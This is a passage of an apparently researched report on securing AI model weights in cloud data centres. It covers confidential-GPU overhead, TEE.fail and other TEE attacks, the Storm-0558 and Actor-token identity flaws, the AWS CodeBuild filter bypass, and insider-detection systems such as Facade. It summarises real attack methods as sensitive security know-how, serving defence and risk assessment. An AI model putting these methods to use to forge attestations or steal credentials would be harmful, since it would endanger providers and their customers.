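Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same Blackwell B200 server with protection on and off. Almost all the slowdown came from communication, while the GPU's calculations ran at about the same speed.

To generate each token, the processor sends the GPU a series of small jobs. Confidential mode added about 12 microseconds to each one. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model answering eight requests at once, the software sent about 185 jobs per step:

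185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

A step took 4.5 milliseconds without protection and 6.8 with it, a difference very close to that estimate. Serving software can avoid most of this delay by recording many jobs in advance and submitting them together. Copying each result back in the background also helps, because otherwise the GPU waits for the encrypted transfer before it starts the next step.

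| Workload | Requests at once | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B on one GPU, standard software | 16 | 34% less output |
| Qwen3-8B on one GPU, standard software | 64 | 39% less output |
| Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU, modified software | 1 to 32 | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) on eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | 8 | None measurable |
| The same model and answer length | 32 | About 3% less output |
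| The same model and answer length | 128 | 5% less output |
| The same model, answers of 256 tokens | 32 | 14% less output |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs | – | 13% more time per step |

With several GPUs, most of the remaining overhead comes from NVLink encryption, which software can't remove. It occurs mainly while the prompt is being processed, when the GPUs exchange a lot of data, so it is a smaller share of the total time when the answer is long. Training involves heavy communication throughout. The overhead added 24% to the training time of the 41-billion-parameter model when it used 8-bit numbers, because the calculations became faster but the encrypted traffic didn't shrink correspondingly.

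Protection makes loading a model much slower. In one measurement, data reached a GPU at 3.5 GB per second with protection and 51.6 GB per second without it. If a terabyte of weights were split evenly across eight GPUs, each loading its share at those speeds, loading would take about 36 seconds instead of 2.4. The delay matters for a service that keeps swapping models, but hardly for a model that runs for weeks. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier Hopper studies that also found slowdowns in processor-to-GPU transfers and model swapping, and notes that Google Cloud already offers confidential virtual machines with H100s.

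Asad and Grunseid work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai and tested a single server. They assumed the protection works and measured only its effect on speed. Their results are still good evidence that speed is no longer a strong reason to run a large model without the protection, at least on one server with well-configured software.

### The GPU depends on the processor

According to Thiergart and colleagues, Blackwell's code checks depend on the processor's TEE, as does its memory isolation. Someone who defeats the processor's protection can therefore also get around the GPU's. The researchers also point out that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to stop.

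Their SL5 draft calls for accelerators that don't need the processor's help. Such a chip would keep its keys in its own secure element, receive the weights encrypted, and lock out the host before decrypting them. It would also resist tampering with its compute cores and memory. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, already removes the processor from the components a customer must trust. But Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware features like these take years to develop, so AI companies need to involve chip makers early.

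### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed a practical risk of that dependence on the processor. In *TEE.fail*, they attacked the connection between a server's processor and its memory modules.

The processor encrypts data before sending it to memory. On the servers the researchers attacked, this encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper can't decrypt it directly, but can tell when a value repeats. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, an eavesdropper who has already seen the ciphertext for each can tell which answer the program reads. Cryptographic software often looks up values in a table according to parts of a secret key, and the researchers recovered keys by recognising which values it had read.

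The researchers observed the traffic with an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. An earlier estimate put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

From a fully updated Intel machine, researchers extracted the key Intel uses to vouch for that machine's attestations. With that key, they could sign a false report about any software on any processor, and a remote verifier would accept it. They then presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own, which let applications pass NVIDIA's check while running without any TEE protection.

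In the sequence described earlier, a customer's key service would approve the false reports and release the weights' decryption key to a machine whose operator could read everything, even though the attack didn't break the GPU's own protection.

AMD's newest processors, based on its Zen 5 design, were also vulnerable. They have a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading a protected machine's encrypted memory, but it can't stop someone from reading that data on the wires to the memory chips. The researchers extracted a program's signing keys from the encryption library OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine. They did not attack AMD's attestation key in this case.

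An attacker needs physical access to a server to fit the device, and control of the host's operating system at its most privileged level. The attack then takes three minutes, according to a press account that Schneier quotes. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* compares it with WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks from a few weeks earlier that worked only on the older DDR4 memory. WireTap also watched encrypted traffic, while Battering RAM made two memory addresses lead to the same place.

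In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the attack affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6, but it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations, for the same reason.

Intel indicated that a software update can't change the memory encryption on its existing processors, according to Chuang and colleagues. An older Intel TEE for personal computers resisted this kind of attack because it encrypted the same data differently on each write. But it protected much less memory, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that its performance overhead was one reason Intel discontinued it. According to the paper, it is unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

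### A software-only attack in 2026

Some attacks on TEEs require only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes one that extracted the secret that attestation relies on from AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP.

AMD had designed SEV-SNP so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't compromise newer versions. Each processor has a secret root value, from which it calculates a different key for each firmware version by applying a one-way hash function repeatedly. In simplified form:

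key for version n = H(key for version n + 1).

A thief with the key for version 5 can calculate the keys for versions 4 and 3, but can't reverse the hash to get the key for version 6. Anyone with the root value can calculate every key. Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the chip's small security processor, through a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021. They then found that the chip protected its secret fuses against reading but not properly against writing. They used this gap to work out the root value, which let them forge a valid report for any firmware version.

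The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to replace the firmware on its board. Confidential computing is supposed to protect customers against this kind of attacker. A remote intruder could also reach the firmware through a poorly secured baseboard management controller (BMC).

Shen and Qin reported the first flaw to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April. In a security notice about the first, AMD recommended protecting the board's firmware storage. The flaw is in code built permanently into the chip at the factory, so no update can remove it from existing processors. Shen and Qin did not establish that later generations have the same weakness. A cautious customer could therefore have its key service reject all Milan processors.

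Updates work better against other flaws. AMD has released firmware and processor updates against several recent attacks on SEV-SNP, and raised the version numbers so customers can check for the fixes through attestation. One of these attacks, StackWarp, let a malicious host alter a protected machine's data or the order in which its program ran.

### Do the guards at the door solve the problem?

Before TEE.fail, Intel and AMD had stated that their server TEEs don't fully protect against physical attacks. The data centre's operator is supposed to keep attackers away from the machines. *TEE Anchor* also says that a tightly guarded data centre is harder to attack this way, because somebody has to install the device in a server.

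Schneier disagrees with the exclusion. He writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." Vendors and providers present confidential computing as a way to use a cloud without trusting its operator, and the operator always has physical access.

Guards make it difficult for an outsider to attack a particular server, but TEE.fail doesn't always require access to that server. A stolen Intel key works on any processor, so an attacker could extract one from a machine they bought. If an AI company's key service accepts every up-to-date Intel chip, it might then send the key that decrypts the weights to a computer in the attacker's home. The attacker would still need the encrypted weights and a way to contact the key service.

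A customer can prevent this by accepting only processors on a list of those known to be in secure buildings. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists or other ways of checking where the hardware is. However, customers usually have to rely on the provider to say where its processors are, so a list helps against outsiders but not against a provider that attacks its own machines.

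Confidential computing still makes it harder for a dishonest provider to steal the weights. Instead of copying them with a command, someone who controls the host needs an unpatched flaw or a technician willing to tamper with the server. This could stop a single rogue administrator, and it means a secret operation needs more people. It can't reliably stop the provider's management, or a state that can compel the provider to cooperate, because either can order both administrators and technicians to take part. The state might also pressure the chip maker, whose certificates the customer has to trust.

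### AWS's alternative

AWS argues that Nitro already protects data in use because it gives operators no access. Wilson adds that the restrictions on operators are legally binding because AWS has written them into its service terms. He also says that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust".

AWS offers attestation too. Since 2020 customers have been able to create Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated areas inside a virtual machine that have no permanent storage or remote login. Since 2025 they have also been able to attest ordinary virtual machines. In both cases, a key service can check the software before releasing a secret.

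Intel's hardware signs the TDX report for a machine that another company operates, whereas AWS designs Nitro's security hardware, operates the host and signs the report itself. A customer can use the Nitro report to check its own software, but it is poor evidence that the weights are secret from AWS. A contract gives the customer legal remedies after a breach but doesn't physically prevent one, and a government order might override it.

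It is reasonable to want cryptographic proof rather than a contract, but an attestation is only a signature, and TEE.fail showed that an attacker can produce a valid signature on a false statement. AWS's approach also removes the privileged access to the host's operating system that the TEE.fail attacker needs. For a customer worried about a rogue employee, Nitro's restrictions may protect as well as a TEE on a host where administrators can still log in. A customer worried about the provider itself gets more from a TEE whose maker is independent, although physical attacks remain possible. If neither is good enough, the remaining option is to run the model on hardware in a building that the customer controls.

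### Apple's and Google's private AI services

Apple and Google use similar methods on a large scale to protect users' requests from their own staff. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for AI tasks too large for its phones and computers. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips. Apple says the system gives administrators no remote login and deletes a user's data after answering the request.

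Before encrypting a request, a user's device checks that the servers receiving it are running software listed in a public log. It then encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it. Apple can add entries to the log but can't quietly remove them. It publishes the software so that outsiders can examine it, and offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. To install a version that spied on users, Apple would have to publish that version or defeat its own hardware checks.

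Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's TPUs inside protected environments, and users' devices check the servers before sending data. NCC Group reviewed the system that year and found that a timing leak in the relay that hides users' internet addresses could identify a user under some conditions. Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users makes the signal noisy. NCC Group also found three problems in the attestation software that could let an attacker disrupt the service, and Google said it was working on fixes.

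Both services protect prompts, and the company that runs the machines owns the weights. By contrast, an AI company that rents servers wants to hide its model from the operator. Apple and Google each design their own AI chips, write the software and control the buildings, so they combine the roles that TEEs are meant to separate. NCC Group's conclusion reflects this, since it found that Google had strongly limited the risk of exposing users' data unless Google as a whole organisation decided to expose it.

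## How have attackers got in through identity systems and management services?

The hardware protections described so far stop people from reading a customer's data without permission, unless they can pass as the customer. If an intruder authenticates to a storage service as an AI company's administrator, the service decrypts the company's files and sends them to the intruder, even though the disk encryption and the hypervisor are working correctly.

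Confidential computing helps here only if the customer also controls the keys. If the customer stores the key to its model weights in the provider's key management service, an impostor with enough permissions can change who may use the key.

### What a token proves

Programs don't usually send a password with every request. They present a token instead, which works like this:

1. The user logs in to an identity service, for example with a password and a second factor.
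2. The identity service writes a short record with the user's name, their organisation, the service the token is for and an expiry time. It signs the record with a private key.
3. The user's software sends this token with each request.
4. The receiving service checks the signature with the matching public key. It should also check that this key may sign for this kind of account, and that the token is meant for this service and organisation and hasn't expired.
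5. If everything passes, the service treats the request as coming from the named user.

Many systems use bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A thief who steals one token can act as one user until it expires, but a thief who steals the signing key can create tokens for anyone the key covers. A second factor doesn't help, because the thief never has to log in. Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud federal systems* reports that, according to the US standards agency, many traditional controls no longer work once a service accepts a valid token.

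### Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the fullest account of the attack, links the group to China. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

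Microsoft has one identity system for consumer accounts and another, now called Entra ID, for organisations, each with its own signing keys. The consumer system was more than 20 years old, and staff replaced its keys by hand. In 2021 Microsoft stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to that process. The key that Storm-0558 obtained dated from 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but it stayed valid because replacements had stopped, and no alert warned staff how old it was.

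A consumer key should have given access only to consumer mailboxes. But customers had asked for a single place where their software could find the public keys for both consumer and enterprise systems. Microsoft provided one without adequately updating the code libraries that check tokens, so some services didn't distinguish between the two kinds of key. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, accepted tokens that the group had signed with the consumer key, which gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

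The group could also have used the key to get into other applications that relied on Microsoft's login system. Microsoft believes the group limited its targets to reduce the risk of detection, so the number of victims is a poor measure of how much the group could have accessed.

### A customer noticed first

The State Department had paid for a premium licence that included a log of access to mailbox contents. Its security staff had recorded which applications normally read the department's mail and written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag anything unusual. They noticed odd activity on 15 June, and the rule raised several alerts the next day. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated it and contacted Microsoft.

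Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices. On its early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, which did not help the investigation. About ten days after the State Department's call, Microsoft realised that its own key had signed tokens its identity system had never issued. Once Microsoft revoked the key, the group began sending phishing messages to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests it had lost access.

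The Commerce Department didn't have the premium licence. Microsoft could turn on the extra logging, but couldn't supply earlier records. The Board recommended that providers include such logs at no extra charge.

### How did the key get out?

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break the cryptography. In September 2023 it announced that the key had most probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when it fails. According to this account, the dump had moved from the isolated signing system to the corporate network, where the group had compromised an engineer's account.

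Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board in November but didn't correct its public statement until March 2024, after repeated questions.

The engineer's account was compromised. In 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a networking company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 broke into an Affirmed engineer's device before Microsoft allowed the device onto its corporate network. The group copied a login token and reused it to enter that network between April and August 2021, looking for documents about identity systems and the management of Azure. Microsoft suspects this intrusion is connected to the key theft because it knows of no other intrusion by the group, but it has no direct evidence.

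When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still had no logs showing how or when the group took the key, so nobody could be sure that Microsoft had closed the route the group used. Nobody had established whether the group had taken other keys.

### Where other providers were ahead

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". It based these conclusions partly on a comparison with other large providers.

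| Question | Microsoft's consumer identity system in 2023 | Practice elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Did the provider really issue this credential? | A valid signature was enough | Google records credentials in a database when it issues them, wherever possible, and checks the record later |
| How often do keys change? | Rarely and by hand, then not at all | Google changes them automatically where possible |
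| How many customers does one key cover? | All consumer customers and, through the flaw, organisations too | AWS gives each user or role its own keys, and Oracle requires each customer to have its own key pair |
| Can a thief reuse a captured credential? | Yes, because it used bearer tokens | AWS signs each request so that the signature authorises only that action |

Google's database check would probably have stopped Storm-0558 even though the group had a stolen key, because a forged token has no matching record in the database. But the check doesn't work for other companies' services that use the provider's login system.

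Google had learned from Operation Aurora, a 2009 intrusion in which the attackers searched for the source code of Google's login system, the engineers who worked on it and the place where Google kept its keys for login cookies. Google's analysts later linked that campaign to at least one entity tied to Storm-0558. The Board criticised Microsoft for not rebuilding its older systems to withstand a threat that the rest of the industry already knew about.

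The information about Google, AWS and Oracle came from the companies' own briefings, and the Board didn't test their systems. The findings about Microsoft are stronger because Microsoft itself supplied many of the damaging facts.

### Midnight Blizzard

In January 2024, while the Board was still working, Microsoft disclosed another intrusion. A group it calls Midnight Blizzard, which the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had read highly sensitive corporate email. In March, Microsoft said the group had also reached some of the company's source code and internal systems.

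This intrusion began in a neglected test account. Such an account may hold nothing valuable, but its permissions can give an attacker access to systems that do. The Board didn't investigate the case, but took it as a sign that Microsoft still hadn't fixed its governance.

### A master key in a test directory

Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* (2025) describes the third Microsoft case, a flaw that a researcher found before any known abuse. Each organisation that uses Entra ID has its own directory of accounts and permissions, which Microsoft calls a tenant. Nothing in one tenant should give access to another.

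Microsoft's own services sometimes need to act for a user. For this they used undocumented credentials called Actor tokens:

1. A service such as Exchange gets an Actor token, which Entra ID signs and which lasts for 24 hours.
2. Exchange puts the Actor token inside a second token that names a user. Nobody signs this outer token.
3. The receiving service checks the signature on the inner token and accepts the user named in the outer one.

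Anyone with an Actor token could therefore name any user. Mollema could get one by adding a login credential to the Exchange application in his own test directory.

In July 2025, while preparing conference talks, he changed the outer token to name a different directory. He sent it to Azure AD Graph, an old interface for managing accounts, and expected it to be rejected because the inner token came from somewhere else. The interface returned only an error that the user didn't exist. When he supplied the number of a real user in the other directory, it returned the data he requested.

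An attacker would have needed the victim directory's identifier, which is public, and one user's internal number. Microsoft assigns these numbers in sequence, so Mollema estimated that guessing a valid one would take minutes to hours. An attacker could find valid numbers even faster through guest accounts. When a company invites an outsider, its directory stores the guest's number from their home directory, so each directory an attacker entered would give access to several more. He thought an attacker could collect, within minutes, the information needed to compromise most directories worldwide. He tested only the individual steps, in directories he was allowed to use.

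Once inside, the attacker could list the directory's Global Administrators and impersonate one. These accounts can grant themselves rights over everything their organisation keeps in Azure, which for an AI company could include the storage that holds its model weights. No customer setting would have prevented this. Reading the directory left no record in the victim's logs, although changes usually did.

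Microsoft fixed the flaw three days after Mollema reported it. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025) gives it the maximum severity score of 10. Microsoft found no abuse in its own records. Customers can't confirm this themselves, because an intruder who only read their directory would have left no trace in it.

### Two missing characters at AWS

AWS has had trouble with a different management service, CodeBuild, which builds and tests software automatically. AWS uses it for some of its own open-source projects on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change. Building a proposed change means running its author's code, so AWS allowed automatic builds only for changes from approved GitHub users.

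Wiz's *CodeBreach* describes how Wiz researchers got around the filter. It compared each user's ID number with the approved ones but lacked the two characters that require an exact match, so a longer ID passed if it contained an approved one. For example, if 123456 was approved, 226123456 would pass.

GitHub assigns ID numbers in order, about 200,000 a day. One in every million ends in any particular six digits, so a suitable ID appeared about every five days. The researchers tracked the current number and prepared 200 automated accounts. They created them all at once when the number they wanted was about 100 away, and one account got it.

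That account then proposed a genuine bug fix to AWS's JavaScript software development kit, with hidden code that copied a GitHub credential from the build machine's memory. The credential had full administrator rights over the project. Wiz found the kit in 66% of cloud environments. The AWS Console, the website where customers manage their accounts, also uses it. An attacker might have used a malicious release to steal credentials from people logging in to the Console.

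The researchers stopped before changing any released code, so they didn't test whether AWS would have caught a malicious version. AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026) lists four affected projects. AWS fixed the filters within 48 hours and found from its logs that nobody else had used the flaw.

In July 2025, a real attacker used a similar weakness to steal a credential through CodeBuild and insert malicious code into Amazon Q for VS Code, an AWS extension for programmers. The code ran on the machines of users who downloaded the infected version, but it failed because of a typing mistake. AWS (2025) confirmed that the attacker had extracted the access token for two of its code repositories. AWS then added protection for credentials in build memory, but the protection did not cover the process that Wiz later used.

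Counting published flaws is a poor way to compare the providers' security. The Board noted that providers don't always disclose flaws they can fix without customers' help, so a more open company can look less secure. Microsoft says it published 53 such flaws between January and November 2025.

### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, a few months after the Storm-0558 intrusion became public. Microsoft's April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future* (2025), puts the work up to then at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. The figures below come from that report, Microsoft's November 2025 summary and its *Securing our future* (2026), published in July 2026. Microsoft measured and reported all of them itself.

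| Measure | Reported progress | Effect on the earlier intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep signing keys in hardware modules and replace them automatically | In place for consumer and Entra ID keys by September 2024 | The 2016 key would have expired before Storm-0558 used it |
| Run the signing service in confidential virtual machines | Consumer service moved by April 2025, and about 95% of Entra ID signing machines by November 2025 | Might have prevented the key theft, depending on how it happened |
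| Check tokens with one standard library | 90% of Entra ID tokens for Microsoft's apps in April 2025, and over 94% of Entra ID tokens within Microsoft in November | Could have kept Storm-0558 out of organisations' mailboxes |
| Remove unused directories and applications | 6.3 million directories by April 2025 and 560,000 more by November; 1.4 million applications by July 2026 | Removes forgotten footholds like Midnight Blizzard's |
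| Reduce applications' excessive privileges | 78% complete in November 2025 | Addresses the kind of power that Actor tokens had |
| Allow production access only from locked-down devices | Required for all production access by November 2025 | Would have limited what the acquired engineer's device could reach |
| Require login methods that resist phishing | 92% of employee accounts in April 2025; 99.97% of user and device pairs in July 2026 | Stops many stolen passwords but not forged tokens |

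The case for replacing keys automatically is the strongest, because the Board found that doing so would have made the 2016 key useless by 2023. The benefit of storing keys in hardware is less certain. Microsoft says only that its changes address the routes it suspects the group used. As with the Azure Integrated HSM, an intruder who can't copy the key might still get the module to use it, in this case to sign a forged token.

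High percentages also don't rule out a serious weakness. The Actor token flaw needed only one old interface with a missing check, and Microsoft had been running the initiative for more than a year and a half when Mollema found it. Practical 365's *Death by Token* criticises the initiative for missing it. Deleting millions of directories is an improvement, but the total doesn't show how many neglected ones remain.

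Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists 5 of 28 objectives as nearly complete and 12 as having made significant progress. Three had reached their target by July 2026, according to the company's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026).

One objective is to check tokens against a record of those Microsoft has issued, as Google does with its own. This could block a forged token however the attacker got the key, which is especially useful when nobody knows how the last key was obtained. Microsoft's November 2025 summary reports "high coverage for critical tokens" but gives no percentage.

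## Can providers detect an intruder or a rogue employee?

Some intruders hold genuine credentials, and some employees misuse access that their job requires. Access checks let both through, so the provider has to detect them by their behaviour. Microsoft did not detect Storm-0558 until a customer alerted it.

### What providers watch

Providers monitor their staff's access to customer data and the reasons staff give for it. At Google, an employee needs a valid business reason, such as a support case. Google Cloud says its system refuses access if the case is closed or the employee isn't linked to it. Google's security team also looks for unusual patterns in approved access.

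Google's daily policy check covers running code, and provenance records let investigators trace a suspicious program back to its source.

Unusual use of a credential can be a sign that it was stolen. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built a simulated cloud provider from Google's published designs and tested 26 types of attack on it. The warning signs include a login from an unknown device, two logins from places too far apart for one person to have made both, and a service calling another for the first time.

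A thief also has to move stolen data out of the provider's systems. In Canale's simulation, the signs of theft include unusually large reads, traffic to a new destination and an engineer's personal job loading a production model's weights. Google Cloud says it collects signals from hosts, services and various points on its network, but doesn't specify which outbound traffic would raise an alarm.

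All of this requires the provider to know which machines it has, because no one will notice that logs are missing from a server they have forgotten. Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative threat overview* therefore lists a current inventory of production systems as one of its monitoring objectives.

### Rules and anomalies

A rule describes something that should never happen, such as a program running without a provenance record or a valid token that the identity service never issued. AWS says nobody can log in to a Nitro host, so any login there would justify an alarm. Such rules produce few false alarms because legitimate work almost never breaks them.

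But someone has to think of each rule in advance. Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) say in *Facade* that attackers' methods and a company's own systems change too quickly for rules to cover everything. Google has used the system described in the paper, also called Facade, since 2018 to look for rogue insiders and for outsiders using employees' accounts.

Facade is an anomaly detector that looks for actions that are unusual for the person taking them, even if no rule forbids them. Simpler detectors often count events, such as how many files somebody downloads. This may catch a thief who copies terabytes of weights, but it would miss one who opens a single document containing a chip design.

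Facade describes each employee by their job and colleagues, including the people they meet with and those whose code they review. It describes each document, database table or internal service by who has used it before. A neural network then scores how badly the two match.

Google has few real attacks to train on, so it makes artificial ones by swapping people. If Alice opened a payroll table and Bob opened a chip design, the training data includes both events as normal. It also includes Alice opening the chip design and Bob opening the payroll table as suspicious. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a perfectly trained model ranks events by a quantity called lift:

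lift = P(action given the person's background) / P(action).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip design accounts for 1 in 10,000 of all file openings at a company. It accounts for 1 in 200 openings by chip engineers, a lift of 50, but only 1 in a million by advertising staff, a lift of 0.01, so an opening by someone in advertising looks suspicious. A file that hardly anyone opens doesn't raise an alarm just for being rare, because its overall probability is low too.

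Facade also groups each person's similar actions over a week and adds up the highest score from each group, so snooping on several unrelated subjects counts for more than reloading one page. It drops odd-looking events if several people with similar colleagues did similar things at about the same time, since they probably had a common business reason. Like two-person approval, this filter assumes that an attacker rarely controls several employees.

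### A test with fifteen volunteers

Google tested Facade on 15 employees who agreed to act as rogue insiders for two weeks. They used their normal credentials to look for sensitive information outside their own work. Some sought unreleased hardware and others AI research, including model weights. Investigators matched about 1,000 recorded events to these attacks and mixed them with the company's normal activity, about 10 billion events a year.

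If analysts investigated the ten most suspicious people each day, Facade would lead them to three or four of the 15 attackers. Kantchelian and colleagues assumed that analysts would recognise every attacker they investigated, so the real number could be lower. They also told the volunteers not to take any data out of the company, so the test didn't measure whether Facade can detect the theft itself.

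Finding about a quarter of the attackers with ten investigations a day is still impressive in a workforce of more than 100,000. It could deter an employee who expects to steal repeatedly, but a spy who needs to succeed only once might accept that risk.

### Why most alerts are false

Most alerts are false when attacks are much rarer than normal work. Kantchelian and colleagues give the example of a company with 10 million events a day, where a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 10,000 false alerts daily.

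The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a provider's staff take 1,000,000 privileged actions a day, and one malicious action occurs every ten days. The detector catches 90% of malicious actions and raises a false alarm on 0.01% of harmless ones. The provider then removes most routine access, leaving 1,000 actions a day.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged actions a day | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
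| Malicious actions a day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Real alerts a day | 0.1 × 90% = 0.09 | 0.1 × 90% = 0.09 |
| False alerts a day | about 100 | about 0.1 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.09 / 100.09 ≈ 0.09% | 0.09 / 0.19 ≈ 47% |

Before the change, analysts have to read about 1,100 alerts to find one real attack, and they will probably start to skim. Afterwards, although the detector is no better, they get roughly one alert every five days and can investigate each properly.

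The real gain may be smaller, because the remaining actions are often emergency repairs, which look unusual even when they are legitimate. If the false-alarm rate rose tenfold to 0.1%, about 8% of alerts would be real, which is still about 90 times better than before. The calculation also assumes that the attacker must use one of the remaining 1,000 actions. An attacker who could hide inside the automation that replaced the other actions would escape this monitoring.

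Good detection therefore depends on privilege separation. Google says it continually replaces privileged access with automation, and AWS limits operators to a fixed list of commands. Both measures leave fewer legitimate actions that an attack could be mistaken for.

Canale's simulation shows that detection gets harder as a fleet grows. Simple pattern matching found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, it found about 1%. Combining weak signals about connected people, devices and services raised detection of attacks that crossed several systems from 62% to 81%, with ten false alarms allowed a day. But when the fleet grew tenfold and the limit stayed the same, the share of attacks found fell by half.

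These results come from an artificial company of 200 people with ideal logs, so they can't establish a real provider's detection rate. On a real set of login records, Canale's methods found the simulated intruders' activity within the limit only once.

Google also tries to save its analysts' time. Chuvakin and Nguyen (2025) report in *How Google Does It* that automated searches generate about 97% of the events its detection team examines. Each event comes with a risk score and background information. The people who write a detection also have to answer its alerts, so they have a good reason to fix it if it is noisy.

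### How long intruders stay hidden

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's arrival and their discovery. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who got hired as remote IT workers.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, based these figures on its investigations of targeted attacks in more than 16 industries. *M-Trends 2026* reports that technology companies made up the largest group, at 17% (Kutscher, 2026). Mandiant doesn't give separate figures for cloud providers, which have their own response teams and may rarely need outside investigators. The figures also exclude undiscovered intrusions, so the true dwell times are probably longer.

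In 52% of Mandiant's cases, the victim found the first evidence itself, compared with 43% a year earlier. An outside organisation warned the victim in 34% of cases, and the attacker did in the other 14%. Ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid, which tends to shorten the overall median time to detection. Somebody stealing model weights for a government has reason to stay hidden, so 122 days is the more relevant figure.

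A thief with 122 days would need to copy only about 95 kilobytes a second to steal a terabyte. An alarm for sudden spikes in traffic would probably miss this. The provider would need to track totals over months or limit outbound bandwidth.

Chuvakin and Nguyen say that Google has reduced its dwell time to hours. They don't say how many intrusions this covers or how Google measured it, and the figure can't include intruders whom Google never found. The figure is plausible for common attacks, but it is weak evidence that Google would detect a patient intelligence agency as quickly.

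Some attackers move much faster than Mandiant's averages. Criminal groups often break in and then pass their access to another group. According to Mandiant, the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Analysts who leave a minor alert until the next day may therefore find a much more dangerous intruder.

### How far back the logs go

Once a provider discovers an intruder, it needs old logs to learn how they got in and what they took. Mandiant describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor used on network equipment and other devices that can't run normal security software, intruders stayed for 393 days on average. A company with 90 days of logs would have no record of roughly the first 300 days of an average case.

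Hyperscalers appear to keep logs for longer. Google can search back "many months", according to Chuvakin and Nguyen. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) sets a two-year minimum for keeping security logs from production systems, and says Microsoft had already applied it to its identity systems. Even two years can be too short. When the State Department noticed Storm-0558 in June 2023, a two-year archive would have reached back only to June 2021, partway through the earlier intrusion that Microsoft suspects led to the key theft.

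Old logs are especially useful when researchers learn something new about an attacker, such as the address of a server the attacker controls. Google can then automatically check its past records for contact with that server. But Chuvakin and Nguyen admit that investigations usually reveal some information Google should have logged but didn't.

Intruders also delete logs. Mandiant advises companies to send copies to a separate central store immediately and to raise an alarm if a machine stops sending them. This defense too relies on privilege separation, because an administrator who controls both the machine and the store can erase both copies.

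### What monitoring can't see

Some attacks leave nothing in the logs. Neither AWS's nor Google's monitoring detected L1TF Reloaded, and Hertogh and colleagues know of no reliable way for a hypervisor to do so. Keeping logs longer wouldn't help against such an attack.

Other attacks leave a complete record that looks like ordinary work. Kantchelian and colleagues say Facade can't detect an employee who misuses files directly related to their own job. An engineer who maintains the storage system for model weights has a good reason to use it every day, so a thief using that engineer's account can look normal. Google says it relies on other defences in such cases.

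Facade also doesn't cover service accounts (the logins that programs use) or AI agents, because they have no meetings or manager from which to infer what they should be doing. This is a large gap for model weights, which are normally loaded through a service account when a model is in use. A provider can set strict rules for the program that loads them, such as allowing it to load only one model and only onto certain machines. But a thief who makes the program misuse its permitted access wouldn't break those rules.

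### What outsiders can infer

No hyperscaler appears to publish the share of real intrusions that its monitoring catches. Google says it measures detection with red teams, staff who simulate attacks, but its security overview gives no results. The Facade test is the closest published substitute, but it covers only one detector on Google's corporate systems. Microsoft reports adding more than 100 detections in the year to July 2026, for a total of more than 350, with a shift towards detecting unusual behaviour rather than known attack patterns. These totals don't show how many attackers the detections catch or how many false alarms they raise.

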